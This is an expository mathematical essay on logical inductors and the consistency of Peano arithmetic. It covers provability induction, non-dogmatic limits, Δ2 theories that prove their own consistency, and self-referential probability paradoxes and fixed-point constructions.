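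Although ACA₀ deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, it is conservative over PA for arithmetical sentences. This means that if ACA₀ proves a sentence that refers only to numbers, PA proves it too. To see why, suppose that PA doesn't prove some arithmetical sentence A. Then there is a model of PA in which A is false. We can extend this to a model of ACA₀ by taking its sets to be all the collections of numbers that arithmetical formulas define in the model. Adding these sets doesn't change any facts about the numbers, so A is still false, and ACA₀ doesn't prove it either.

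"The search ends every day" refers only to programs and fractions, so it is an arithmetical sentence. So are Con(PA) → ∀φ Conv(φ) and the versions of ∀φ Conv(φ) for the modified programs. ACA₀ proves all of these, so PA does too, because the two theories prove the same arithmetical sentences. For the same reason, ACA₀ doesn't prove Con(PA), which is also arithmetical and which PA doesn't prove.

Eisenstat's prior needs less of this machinery. A large enough finite number of random draws determines, with probability as close to 1 as we like, whether the events in its convergence proof occur. A proof in PA can therefore replace the probabilities with finite sums of fractions and bound the error.

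As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof about logical inductors in Lean, Coq or Isabelle, the main proof-checking programs. The closest work appears to be *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which uses Lean to check results about players that can read each other's source code. Some of these results depend on arguments like Löb's theorem. The formalisation adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

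Checking the convergence theorem in Lean would confirm that logical inductors converge, but not that PA can prove it. Lean's logic is much stronger than PA and can prove Con(PA), so a proof in Lean could use the consistency of PA without assuming it. To check the claims about PA, one would have to define PA's proofs inside Lean and show that the required proof exists.

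## What can the process say about the consistency of its own theory?

PA can't prove Con(PA), but a process that assigns probabilities to PA's sentences must still assign one to Con(PA). A logical inductor over PA becomes nearly certain that PA has no short proof of a contradiction, even if "short" allows proofs far too long for anyone to check. Its probability for Con(PA) itself converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 that depends on the algorithm.

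### Contradictions up to a given length

Let Con(PA, m) be the sentence "no proof of 0=1 from the axioms of PA has m or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every computable function f,

P_n(Con(PA, f(n))) → 1 as n grows

The function can grow as fast as you like. For example, f(n) could be A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function. A(4, 4) has more digits than anyone could write out.

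The first of the proof's two steps shows that PA proves each of these sentences. A program can compute f(n) and check whether any text of up to f(n) symbols is a PA proof of 0=1. PA is consistent, so the program finds none, and PA can verify the whole computation.

The second step is a general theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. Suppose a program outputs one theorem a day, φ₁, φ₂, …, taking time polynomial in n to write φₙ. Then P_n(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Provability induction applies to the consistency sentences because they contain the program for f rather than the value f(n), so they are short even when f(n) is enormous.

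A simple trader shows why provability induction holds. If the price of φₙ on day n is below $0.95 for infinitely many n, the trader can buy one share at such a price and wait until the deductive process outputs φₙ, when the share becomes worth $1 in every plausible world. It then does the same with the next theorem priced below $0.95. It never has more than 95 cents at stake and gains at least 5 cents each time, so it exploits the market. Each wait may be extremely long, but the definition of exploitation sets no time limit. Buying a fraction of a share when the price is close to the threshold makes the trader continuous in the prices.

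This argument doesn't depend on PA being the inductor's own theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can recognise, including theories stronger than PA. For instance, PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, but it can prove that no proof of a contradiction in ZFC has fewer than a million symbols, if that is true.

### Recognising inconsistent theories

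Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two theorems are unimpressive on their own. A crude algorithm could satisfy both by treating every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction, but it would be wrong about every inconsistent theory whose contradiction it had not yet found.

Suppose an efficient program outputs one inconsistent theory a day, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the inconsistency of that day's theory, P_n("Tₙ is inconsistent"), then tends to 1 as n grows. This follows from provability induction, because a proof of a contradiction in Tₙ is finite, so PA can verify that it exists.

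For example, let Tₙ be PA together with the negation of Con(PA, A(n, n)). PA proves Con(PA, A(n, n)), so Tₙ is inconsistent. The obvious way to find the contradiction is to check every possible proof of up to A(n, n) symbols, which is infeasible even for n = 4. The inductor still learns to give the inconsistency of Tₙ a probability close to 1 by day n.

The theorem only covers lists on which every theory is inconsistent. No computable process could do as well on a list that contains PA + φ for every sentence φ. If its probabilities of inconsistency tended to 1 for the inconsistent theories on the list and to 0 for the others, a program could compare P_n with 1/2 and find out, with finitely many exceptions, which sentences PA refutes. No program can do that. (This is a direct derivation.)

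PA is consistent exactly when a program that searches for a contradiction in PA never halts, so asking whether PA is consistent amounts to asking whether that program halts. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any efficiently generated list of programs that run forever and any computable function f, the probability the process assigns to the nth program halting within f(n) steps tends to 0. This holds even if PA can't prove that any of the programs runs forever.

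### The unbounded statement

Con(PA) is the statement that Con(PA, m) holds for every m. PA doesn't prove Con(PA), by the second incompleteness theorem, and doesn't refute it either, because Con(PA) is true and PA proves only true sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limit of a logical inductor is non-dogmatic. If PA doesn't refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0, and if PA doesn't prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1. Therefore

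0 < P∞(Con(PA)) < 1

The proof uses a trader that starts with $1. When the price of φ falls below 1/2, the trader buys one share for at most 50 cents. When it falls below 1/4, the trader buys another for at most 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for a total of at most $1. Since PA doesn't refute φ, on every day there is some plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth $1. The trader's plausible net worth would then be bounded below but not above, so the trader would exploit the market.

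PA may never settle φ, so the trader may never collect any money, but its net worth in plausible worlds is enough for exploitation.

Since P∞ is also coherent, it gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA. The sentences with limiting probability 1 are therefore exactly the theorems of PA, so a logical inductor doesn't get around incompleteness.

Accepting every sentence with a limiting probability above 0.9 wouldn't produce a better theory. The accepted sentences might include Con(PA), but they could also contradict one another. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, but they can't all lose.

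An inductor over a theory Γ of the kind Garrabrant and colleagues consider gives "Γ is consistent" a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, provided that Γ doesn't refute its own consistency. They omit this condition, but it is necessary. For example, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves that PA, and hence any theory containing PA, is inconsistent. An inductor over this theory therefore gives the theory's consistency a limiting probability of 0. Its probability for each bounded statement still approaches 1, because those statements are true and the theory can verify them.

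### How much the limit leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you condition a logical inductor over PA on a sentence ψ, the conditional probabilities form a logical inductor over PA + ψ. PA is compatible with both Con(PA) and its negation, so an inductor over PA has to leave Con(PA) open to allow conditioning on either.

A stronger result holds for infinite lists. If a program can list some sentences that are jointly consistent with PA, then their limiting probabilities are all at least some single ε > 0. For example, suppose we start with PA, add Con(PA), then add the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on forever. Let φₖ be the conjunction of the first k sentences added. All these sentences are true, so every φₖ has a limiting probability of at least ε. The limit therefore gives positive probability to PA and all the added sentences being true together. A computable,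 propositionally coherent prior can't do this, since it gives even the theorems of PA joint probability 0.

There is a lower bound for single sentences as well. If PA doesn't refute φ, then

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ))

where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor. Short programs can print Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA), so the bound protects both. But the theorem doesn't say how large C is, so it doesn't tell us whether P∞(Con(PA)) is high or low.

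### Contradictions of infinite length

Suppose that P∞(Con(PA)) = 0.7, and let f be any computable function. On a late enough day n, the inductor assigns a probability of about 0.3 to PA being inconsistent, but nearly all of that probability goes to cases where the shortest contradiction is longer than f(n) symbols.

This can be coherent because PA has nonstandard models. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The standard model contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, while nonstandard models contain additional elements. Every consistent theory has a model (Gödel's completeness theorem), so PA + ¬Con(PA) has a model M.

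Since ¬Con(PA) is true in M, some object c in M satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of 0=1". But c can't be any of 0, 1, 2 and so on, because PA proves of each one that it doesn't code such a proof, and everything PA proves is true in M. So c is a nonstandard number, larger in M than all the ordinary ones. From outside M, we can see that c doesn't code a real proof, because real proofs have finite length, but no formula of arithmetic separates the ordinary numbers from the rest within M.

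Each bounded sentence Con(PA, f(n)) is true in every model of PA, including M, because it concerns only proofs of ordinary length, but Con(PA) is false in M.

This explains the inductor's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues use a theorem of Gaifman's to show that P∞ is a probability distribution over the completions of PA, so P∞(φ) is the total weight of the completions that contain φ. Every completion contains all the bounded sentences. In the example, the completions that contain ¬Con(PA) have a total weight of 0.3, and all their models are nonstandard. The deductive process never rules these completions out, because it outputs only theorems of PA, which are true in every model of PA.

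Gaifman's condition on probabilities would rule them out. Mercier and colleagues' version for universal sentences requires the probability of ∀x ψ(x) to equal the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of its instances. If ψ(x) means that x does not code a proof of 0=1, every such conjunction has probability 1 in the limit P∞, so Con(PA) would need probability 1 too. In the example, its probability is 0.7. But no limit-computable assignment that is coherent with PA can satisfy the condition for every sentence.

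Garrabrant and colleagues accept the objection that their bounded theorem is about computations that search for contradictions, not the consistency of the Peano axioms. If you only want to know whether an actual search will find a contradiction, the bounded statements are enough. The general statement, Con(PA), matters when you want to add it as an axiom and use its consequences.

### The algorithm chooses the number

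The definition of a logical inductor doesn't determine P∞(Con(PA)). For any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.9, you can modify the published algorithm so that the probability it assigns to Con(PA) converges to that fraction.

The published algorithm combines many traders with limited budgets and sets prices at which the combination gains less than $1 in total in any world. A modified version could add a trader with no budget limit that trades only Con(PA), at most one share a day. This trader buys below $0.90, sells above it, and trades less as the price nears $0.90.

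If you value each share at exactly $0.90, every one of these trades is profitable. That valuation averages the trader's net worth over two kinds of worlds, with weight 0.9 on worlds where Con(PA) is true and 0.1 on worlds where it is false. The combination gains less than $1 and the other traders can lose only a limited amount in total, so the new trader's gains are bounded in both kinds of worlds, and so is their average. If the price settled anywhere other than $0.90, that average would rise by roughly the same amount every day and grow without limit, so the price can't settle anywhere else.

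The price does settle, because the modified market is still a logical inductor. The average never falls below 0, so the new trader could lose a large amount in one kind of world only by gaining a large amount in the other. Its gains are bounded, so its losses are too, and no other trader can make unlimited profits from them.

Replacing 0.9 with 0.001 produces another logical inductor. Both inductors receive the same theorems on the same days, and all the general theorems about logical inductors apply to both, yet the second inductor's probability for Con(PA) converges to a limit near 0. The limiting probability of Con(PA) is therefore not evidence about whether PA is consistent.

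Averaging several logical inductors may not produce a more neutral one, because the average may not be a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives an example with two logical inductors over PA, P and Q. Let φₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when P_n(φₙ) is below 1/2. P's price for φₙ on day n tends to 1/2. Q is built to also withstand slower traders that have time to compute P_n(φₙ), so its price on day n gets close to 1 when φₙ is true and to 0 when it is false. The average of the two prices is then close to 3/4 or 1/4. A trader can make about 25 cents per share by buying shares priced near 3/4 and selling those priced near 1/4.

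Most weighted averages of two different inductor limits are not the limit of any inductor. Eisenstat asked in a comment on that post whether such averages always are, and a reply points out that there are uncountably many of them but only countably many inductors. The reply leaves open whether an average with rational or computable weights is always the limit of some inductor.

It is also unclear how far two limits can differ over infinitely many sentences. *Universal Inductors* describes a variant whose probabilities obey the laws of probability on every day and which takes in theorems only by conditioning on them. The post leaves open whether, for any two such processes, there is a positive ε such that one limit gives every finite string of outcomes at least ε times the probability the other gives it.

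### Theories that can withdraw their axioms

The sentences to which an inductor gives limiting probability 1 are exactly the theorems of PA, so a program can list them all. Gödel's theorem applies to theories whose theorems a program can list, but it doesn't automatically apply to a theory that is only the limit of a series of revisions.

Robert Jeroslow studied such theories in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories* (1975). An experimental logic is a program that accepts sentences over time and may later withdraw them. It converges if it eventually accepts or rejects each sentence for good, and its theorems are then the sentences it accepts for good. These theorems are limit computable, or Δ2, because the program's verdict on each sentence eventually stops changing.

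A complete Δ2 theory that contains PA can prove a sentence expressing its own consistency. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories*, report that Jeroslow had already found a consistent Δ2 extension of PA that proves its own consistency, and give a general construction. In the simplest case, the construction produces a theory T, the Lindenbaum completion of PA, by going through a list of sentences that starts with Con(PA) and adding each sentence or its negation.

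PA can prove that if a theory is consistent, it stays consistent when you add either φ or ¬φ. By induction, every stage in the construction of T is consistent if PA is. Any contradiction in T would use only finitely many axioms and would already appear at some stage. This gives

PA ⊢ Con(PA) → Con(T)

Here Con(T) is the usual consistency sentence, except that it uses a formula describing the construction where Con(PA) uses one describing the axioms of PA. Con(PA) is consistent with PA and comes first on the list, so T contains it. Hence T ⊢ Con(T).

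This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to theories whose axioms a program can list. Its usual proof requires that whenever a theory proves φ, it also proves that it proves φ. PA meets this condition because it can check any finite proof. But whether a sentence belongs to T depends on whether certain sets of sentences are consistent, which no finite computation can confirm. Chao and Seraji point out that the condition can therefore fail for T.

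T is complete and proves its own consistency, so there is a sentence that T proves while also proving that T does not prove it. To see this, let G be a sentence such that T proves G ↔ "T does not prove G". Since T is complete, it proves either G or ¬G. If T proves G, it also proves that T does not prove G. If T proves ¬G, it also proves that T proves G, and therefore, by the consistency it proves of itself, that T does not prove ¬G.

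### What a theory's proof of its own consistency is worth

T's proof of its own consistency gives very little assurance. It relies on Con(PA), which T contains only because we put it first on the list, so anyone who doubts that PA is consistent has no reason to accept the proof. If we had put ¬Con(PA) first, the same method would have produced another complete and consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency.

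T also proves false sentences, because every complete and consistent Δ2 theory that contains PA proves that some program halts when it actually runs forever. To derive this directly, suppose that such a theory never does so. Since it is complete and contains PA, it then correctly settles whether each program halts. A program with a halting oracle can decide which sentences belong to the theory, and the theory can prove that each step of this program is correct, including the oracle's answers. But the diagonal lemma then gives a sentence on which the deciding program is wrong, which is a contradiction, just as it does for any program meant to separate PA's theorems from its refutable sentences.

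A theory that proves false sentences can even prove its own consistency trivially. Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026) show how in *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*. Suppose a Δ2 theory proves a false Π2 sentence θ, and describe its axioms as "the sentences that satisfy the old description, provided that θ is false". Since θ is false, the new description picks out the same axioms. But the theory proves θ, so it proves that no sentence fits the new description. It can then prove that the theory described this way is consistent, because a theory with no axioms is consistent. This applies to T, since a false claim that a program halts is equivalent to a false Π2 sentence.

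Allen Hazen suggested that experimental logics might represent the human mathematical mind, which changes its axioms over time. In *Experimental Logics, Mechanism and Knowable Consistency* (2012), Martin Kaså doubted that they show how such a mind could know its own consistency. T supports this doubt because it proves its own consistency but is wrong about what it proves.

Revising axioms doesn't remove the obstacle for theories that avoid false claims about halting. Chao and Seraji prove that if a Δ2 theory contains PA and never proves that a program halts when it doesn't, it can't prove that it has this property. For a theory that contains PA, having this property is the same as proving no false Π2 sentence, because every false Π2 sentence has a false instance that is equivalent to the claim that some program halts.

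Suzuki and Yokoyama give a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that a theory S proves no false Π2 sentence and proves that it doesn't. S's proof of this uses only finitely many of its axioms. Let F be the finite theory consisting of these axioms, enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, and the true statements that all of these are axioms of S. If F were inconsistent, S would prove that at least one of these listed axioms is not an axiom of S. That would be a false Π2 sentence, so F is consistent. F can carry out the same reasoning, because it proves that S proves no false Π2 sentence and that all the listed axioms belong to S. So F proves its own consistency, which the ordinary second incompleteness theorem rules out.

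The theory that consists of PA and all true Π1 sentences contrasts with T. Its axioms are limit computable, since a program can accept every Π1 sentence at first and withdraw any for which it finds a counterexample. The theory proves Con(PA), which is a true Π1 sentence, and it proves nothing false. Chao and Seraji show that it can't prove its own consistency.

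## How can the process hold beliefs about its own probabilities without paradox?

The second incompleteness theorem limits what PA can prove about its own proofs. A process that assigns probabilities to sentences faces another difficulty, because PA can also express sentences about those probabilities. Logical inductors handle this by estimating their own current probabilities more and more accurately without becoming certain of the exact values.

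The hard cases are variants of the earlier sentence about day 100. For each day n, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence χₙ with

PA ⊢ χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < 1/2

PA can prove or refute χₙ once the program has printed that day's price, so the puzzle is what to print on day n.

### Why certainty about the price defeats itself

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) shows that the seemingly harmless principle that a reasoner always knows its own probabilities contradicts the laws of probability once a sentence can refer to its own probability. Under this principle, if P(φ) = x, then P("P(φ) = x") = 1.

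Let χ be true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 1/2. If the reasoner is certain of its own probabilities, it cannot consistently give χ any value. Suppose it gives χ probability 0.3. That figure implies χ, so the probability must be 1, and the same holds for any other value below 1/2, including 0. If the probability is 1/2 or more, χ is false, so the probability must be 0.

We can put the same problem in terms of money. A bettor who knows that the price of χ is 30 cents can buy a share and collect $1, and one who knows that it is 70 cents can sell a share and never pay out. Whatever the price, a bettor who knows it exactly gains at least 50 cents per share.

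### Setting the price on one day

A logical inductor doesn't have to withstand that bettor, because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. The following example applies a simplified version of the algorithm to one sentence, with illustrative numbers.

Suppose that on day 20, the combined trader's order for χ₂₀ at price x is

50 × (0.50 − x) shares

with a maximum of one share bought or sold. At 49 cents it buys half a share, and χ₂₀ would be true, so it would gain 25.5 cents. At 51 cents it sells half a share, and χ₂₀ would be false, so it would gain the same amount. Since the order changes continuously from buying to selling, it must pass through zero, which happens here at exactly 50 cents. At that price the trader does nothing and gains nothing.

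The algorithm only needs to approximate this price. It searches for a fraction at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻²⁰ dollars in any world, and any fraction within about 0.00000004 of 0.50 qualifies. Whether χ₂₀ is true depends on which of these fractions the search finds first, and χ₂₀ is false if that fraction is 1/2.

If the search found 1/2 every day, every χₙ would be false, and a trader could profit by selling a share of each one for 50 cents. Suppose the combined trader includes a seller who sells a tenth of a share at any price. The total order is now 50 × (0.50 − x) − 0.1, which is zero at 49.8 cents. But at that price χₙ is true, so the seller loses about 5 cents. The seller's budget is limited, so it can't keep taking these losses.

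The price also moves closer to 50 cents as traders with steeper rules join. If the 50 in the order were 5,000, the same seller would lower the price only to 49.998 cents. A trader with a discontinuous rule, who bought a whole share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or more, would gain at least 50 cents whatever price the algorithm set, so the definition of a logical inductor has to exclude that trader.

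### The paradox resistance theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this happens in every logical inductor. Let p be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and replace 1/2 by p in the definition of χₙ. Then

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n grows

To see why, suppose the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days, for some fixed ε > 0. A trader can buy χₙ on those days, buying less as the price nears p and nothing at p or above. It buys only when the price is below p, which is when χₙ is true, and running the program gives a proof of χₙ in PA. The trader can therefore wait for each share to pay off before buying another, and it exploits the market as the trader behind provability induction does. If the price is above p + ε on infinitely many days, a trader can sell in the same way. Neither can happen in a logical inductor, so the price converges to p.

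In the published proof, the trader on day n trades at full strength once the price is at least 1/n from the threshold. A direct check shows that the proof also works with 2⁻ⁿ in place of 1/n, so the price is eventually always within 2⁻ⁿ of the threshold. The same is true of any other efficiently computable margin that shrinks to zero.

The price of χₙ is so close to the threshold p that the process is uncertain which side of p it is on. PA proves that χₙ is equivalent to the statement that its price is below p, and logical inductors learn to give such provably equivalent sentences similar prices. The process therefore assigns a probability of about p to the price of χₙ being below p. For p = 0.8, that is about 80% for "below" and 20% for "at or above".

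These figures also match how often each case occurs, at least in a weak sense. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often, but their theorem doesn't rule out the proportion moving away from 0.8 in between.

### What the process knows about its other prices

Most sentences aren't paradoxical, and for these a logical inductor's knowledge of its own prices is much more useful. Suppose an efficient program outputs a sentence φₙ each day, along with a margin δₙ that shrinks to zero. Let aₙ and bₙ be the ends of an interval, which may themselves depend continuously on the prices. Let ψₙ be the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ". Garrabrant and colleagues' introspection theorem states that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

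- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval and more than δₙ from both ends, then Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval and at least δₙ from both ends, then Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ.

For example, suppose the interval is from 0.6 to 0.8 and the margin is 0.01. If the price of φₙ is 0.73 on a late enough day, the process assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that the price is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the price is 0.798, the theorem guarantees nothing that day. The margin can shrink as fast as 2⁻ⁿ, though the errors may then take longer to become small.

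The proof resembles the previous one. A trader buys ψₙ when the price of φₙ is inside the interval. The amount it buys rises from zero at the interval's ends to a full share at a distance of δₙ from them. The trader never buys a false sentence, so the price of ψₙ must approach 1 on the days when the trader buys a full share. Another trader sells ψₙ when the price of φₙ is outside the interval.

The algorithm searches for all of a day's prices together, including those of φₙ and ψₙ, so it doesn't fix the price of φₙ before setting the price of ψₙ. During the search, the traders' orders for ψₙ depend on whatever price of φₙ is being tried.

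A logical inductor can also estimate its own price as a quantity. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 on day n as the average of the n probabilities

Pₙ("X > 0"), Pₙ("X > 1/n"), …, Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")

"Logical Induction" proves that the difference between the process's expectation of its own probability, Eₙ(Pₙ(φₙ)), and the probability itself, Pₙ(φₙ), approaches zero as n grows. Suppose that on day 10 the process gives a sentence probability 0.73 and already has accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. It then gives probability close to 1 to this value exceeding each of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, and close to 0 to it exceeding 0.8 or 0.9. Its expectation is the average of these ten probabilities, about 0.8, which differs from 0.73 by less than 0.1. The thresholds get closer together every day, which reduces the error from rounding.

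This works even for the paradoxical sentences. If the price of χₙ is very close to 0.5, the process may be completely uncertain whether the price exceeds 0.5, but that affects only one of the n terms. A process can therefore have an accurate expectation of its own price while being quite unsure which side of a threshold the price is on.

### Should a rational reasoner obey the laws of probability here?

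Not everyone agrees that a price near 50 cents is the right response. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from Hilary Greaves in which Alice hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and she can't fake a lack of confidence.

Philosophers often defend the laws of probability by appeal to accuracy. One way to measure the inaccuracy of someone's beliefs is to count a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between each probability they assign and the sentence's value, and add up the squares. If Alice's beliefs break the laws of probability, some other set of beliefs obeys them and has a lower total whether or not she gets the promotion.

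Suppose an employee gives probability 0.5 to getting a promotion and 1 to not getting it. If we hold her boss's decision fixed, 0.25 and 0.75 would be more accurate. Her total squared error would be 1.125 instead of 1.25 if she gets the promotion, and 0.125 instead of 0.25 if she doesn't.

But her boss's decision depends on her beliefs. With 0.25 and 0.75 she gets the promotion, and her total is 1.125. With 0.5 and 1 she doesn't get it, and her total is 0.25. The lowest total she can get while obeying the laws of probability is 0.5, with 0.5 and 0.5. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that when Alice evaluates a set of beliefs, she should consider only the outcomes that could occur if she held them. By this standard, rationality requires her to break the laws of probability.

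Campbell-Moore replies that Caie's standard has much worse consequences. It can also require someone to have negative degrees of belief, to be wrong about their own beliefs, or to assign different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences. Its requirements can even depend on how one measures inaccuracy. A similar change to the betting argument for the laws of probability has similar effects, but the two modified arguments sometimes lead to different requirements.

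Campbell-Moore suggests that Alice should instead estimate the accuracy of possible beliefs using the beliefs she has now. If she gives 0.5 to each outcome, she expects an inaccuracy of 0.5 from her present beliefs and 0.75 from Caie's alternative, so she has no reason to switch. This works only if Alice isn't certain that her degree of belief is exactly 0.5. If she were certain, she would know she won't get the promotion.

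Caie treats adopting a belief as an act and judges it by its results, while Campbell-Moore treats a belief as an estimate of something that is already true or false. Caie's reasoning seems right if Alice can choose her beliefs and wants only for them to be accurate. But someone with that aim would also have reason to believe things merely because believing them makes them true, which is a strange requirement to build into the definition of rational belief.

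Logical inductors fit Campbell-Moore's position in this dispute. Their prices for χₙ and its negation both tend to 1/2, so their inaccuracy on these two sentences tends to 0.5, twice what Caie's standard would allow. This doesn't refute Caie, because the definition of a logical inductor doesn't require prices that would be accurate if adopted.

Betting raises a harder question for logical inductors. Campbell-Moore shows that in cases like Alice's, a bettor can find a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who bets according to their degrees of belief, whatever these are. She concludes that one shouldn't bet that way in such cases. A logical inductor has to, because its prices are offers to trade. It avoids loss only because the definition excludes anyone who can react sharply to the exact price. The theorem therefore doesn't protect it against a person who reads the printed price of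 χₙ and then trades at it.

Other responses drop the requirement of a single probability. Campbell-Moore develops a theory in which self-referential sentences have intervals of probability, and in *How to express self-referential probability*, the interval can be as wide as 0 to 1. Some laws of probability then fail, so "A or not A" may not get probability 1. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgement about such sentences. This is hard to combine with a market that must price everything, though a price that hovers at the threshold has some of the same effect.

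### A probability symbol inside the language

Three years before logical induction, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found another way to let probabilities refer to themselves. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth.

They start with a consistent theory T, add a new symbol P to its language, and look for a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of the extended language. The assignment should agree with what its own sentences state about P. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, the most obvious requirement is too strong. It would demand, for all fractions a and b, that

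a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) < 1. If P(G) < 1, the requirement gives the statement "P(G) < 1" probability 1. G is equivalent to that statement, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, the statement "P(G) < 1" also has probability 1, and the other direction of the requirement makes it true, which is again a contradiction.

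The authors keep only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Under the principle, the assignment is certain of every true strict inequality between one of its own probabilities and a fraction. For a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) < 0.3, this forces P(G) to be 0.3. Any lower value would make the assignment certain of G, and any higher value would make it certain of ¬G. At 0.3, it is certain that P(G) is between 0.29999 and 0.30001, and in every narrower interval around 0.3. But it gives probability 0.3 to P(G) < 0.3 and probability 0.7 to P(G) ≥ 0.3.

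This resembles what a logical inductor does with χₙ, but a logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices have a margin of error that shrinks over time, while any error here is at most infinitesimal.

### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every theorem of T. For any assignment Q in A, list every true strict inequality about Q's probabilities, written as a sentence with the symbol P. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every sentence on this list. If Q belongs to f(Q), then Q satisfies the principle.

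Kakutani's theorem requires A and f to meet several conditions. A is compact and convex, which means roughly that the limit of any convergent sequence of assignments in A is also in A, and so is the average of any two assignments in A. The set f(Q) is also convex, and it is nonempty because we can take a model of T and interpret the new symbol P as Q.

The last condition is that f has a closed graph, meaning that if Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … converge to Q, R₁, R₂, R₃, … converge to R, and each Rₘ belongs to f(Qₘ), then R belongs to f(Q). This holds because the inequalities are strict. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Qₘ(φ) for all large enough m. Each such Rₘ then assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies strictly between a and b, and therefore so does R. This step would fail with exact equalities, since Qₘ(φ) could approach 0.3 without ever equalling it.

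We can see how this works for the sentence G with threshold 0.3 by plotting only its probability. Every assignment in f(Q) gives G probability 1 if Q(G) is below 0.3, and probability 0 if Q(G) is above 0.3. At 0.3, f allows any value from 0 to 1. The graph is a step down from 1 to 0 with a vertical line joining the two levels, and the fixed point is where the diagonal crosses that line, at 0.3. Without the vertical line, the diagonal would pass through the gap and there would be no fixed point.

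The proof doesn't give a way to compute the assignment. If T contains PA, no program can compute it, because no assignment coherent with PA is computable.

The loophole in Tarski's theorem is also limited. The assignment describes itself almost perfectly, but it only has to be coherent with T, so it can still give a true sentence of arithmetic a low probability.

### The price of infinite precision

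The principle conflicts with a natural rule about infinite conjunctions. An example is the sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) < 1. As before, P(G) can't be below 1, so P(G) = 1. The assignment therefore gives probability 1 to the statement P(G) < 1. The principle also makes it give probability 1 to each statement P(G) > 1 − 1/k, where k is a positive whole number.

Suppose T can prove that any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/k for some positive whole number k. Then the assignment is certain that there is a k with P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/k, although it gives probability 0 to this for k = 1, for k = 2, and so on. Logicians call a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves that some whole number has a property but refutes this for each number separately. The sentences that the assignment is certain of form such a theory. (This version of the argument is a direct derivation.)

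An ω-inconsistent theory can still be consistent, because it can have nonstandard models, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. The assignment puts all its probability on completions that have only nonstandard models, so it violates Gaifman's condition as badly as possible.

According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the assignment must give probability 0 to the general claim that it is coherent and obeys a version of the principle. The following short argument for the original principle may differ from the published one. Let E be the claim that P is coherent with T and obeys the principle, and suppose E and G are both true. Then P(G) < 1, so by the principle P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(G) < 1. Since T proves that statement equivalent to G, coherence gives P(G) = 1, a contradiction. So E implies ¬G, and since G has probability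 1, E has probability 0.

### One day's prices and a completed assignment

The theorems about logical inductors concern the numbers a program prints on a finite day. A paradoxical sentence χₙ leaves the process uncertain on day n, but PA eventually proves or refutes it, so P∞(χₙ) is 1 or 0. Alice's case is similar, because her boss's decision settles whether she was right. The 2013 principle concerns a single completed assignment, with no later day on which anyone could settle G. The sentence with threshold 0.3 keeps probability 0.3 permanently.

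Statements about P∞ fall between these two cases. P∞ belongs to a particular program, but there may be no finite computation that settles whether P∞(φ) is below 1/2. PA will prove any true sentence about today's prices that a trader buys, but it may never prove a true sentence about the limit. The introspection theorem therefore doesn't extend to the limit.

The 2013 existence proof doesn't help either. It uses a new symbol that T has no axioms about, so we can choose the assignment and the symbol's interpretation together. But P∞ is defined by a formula about a program, and PA already proves many things about that program.

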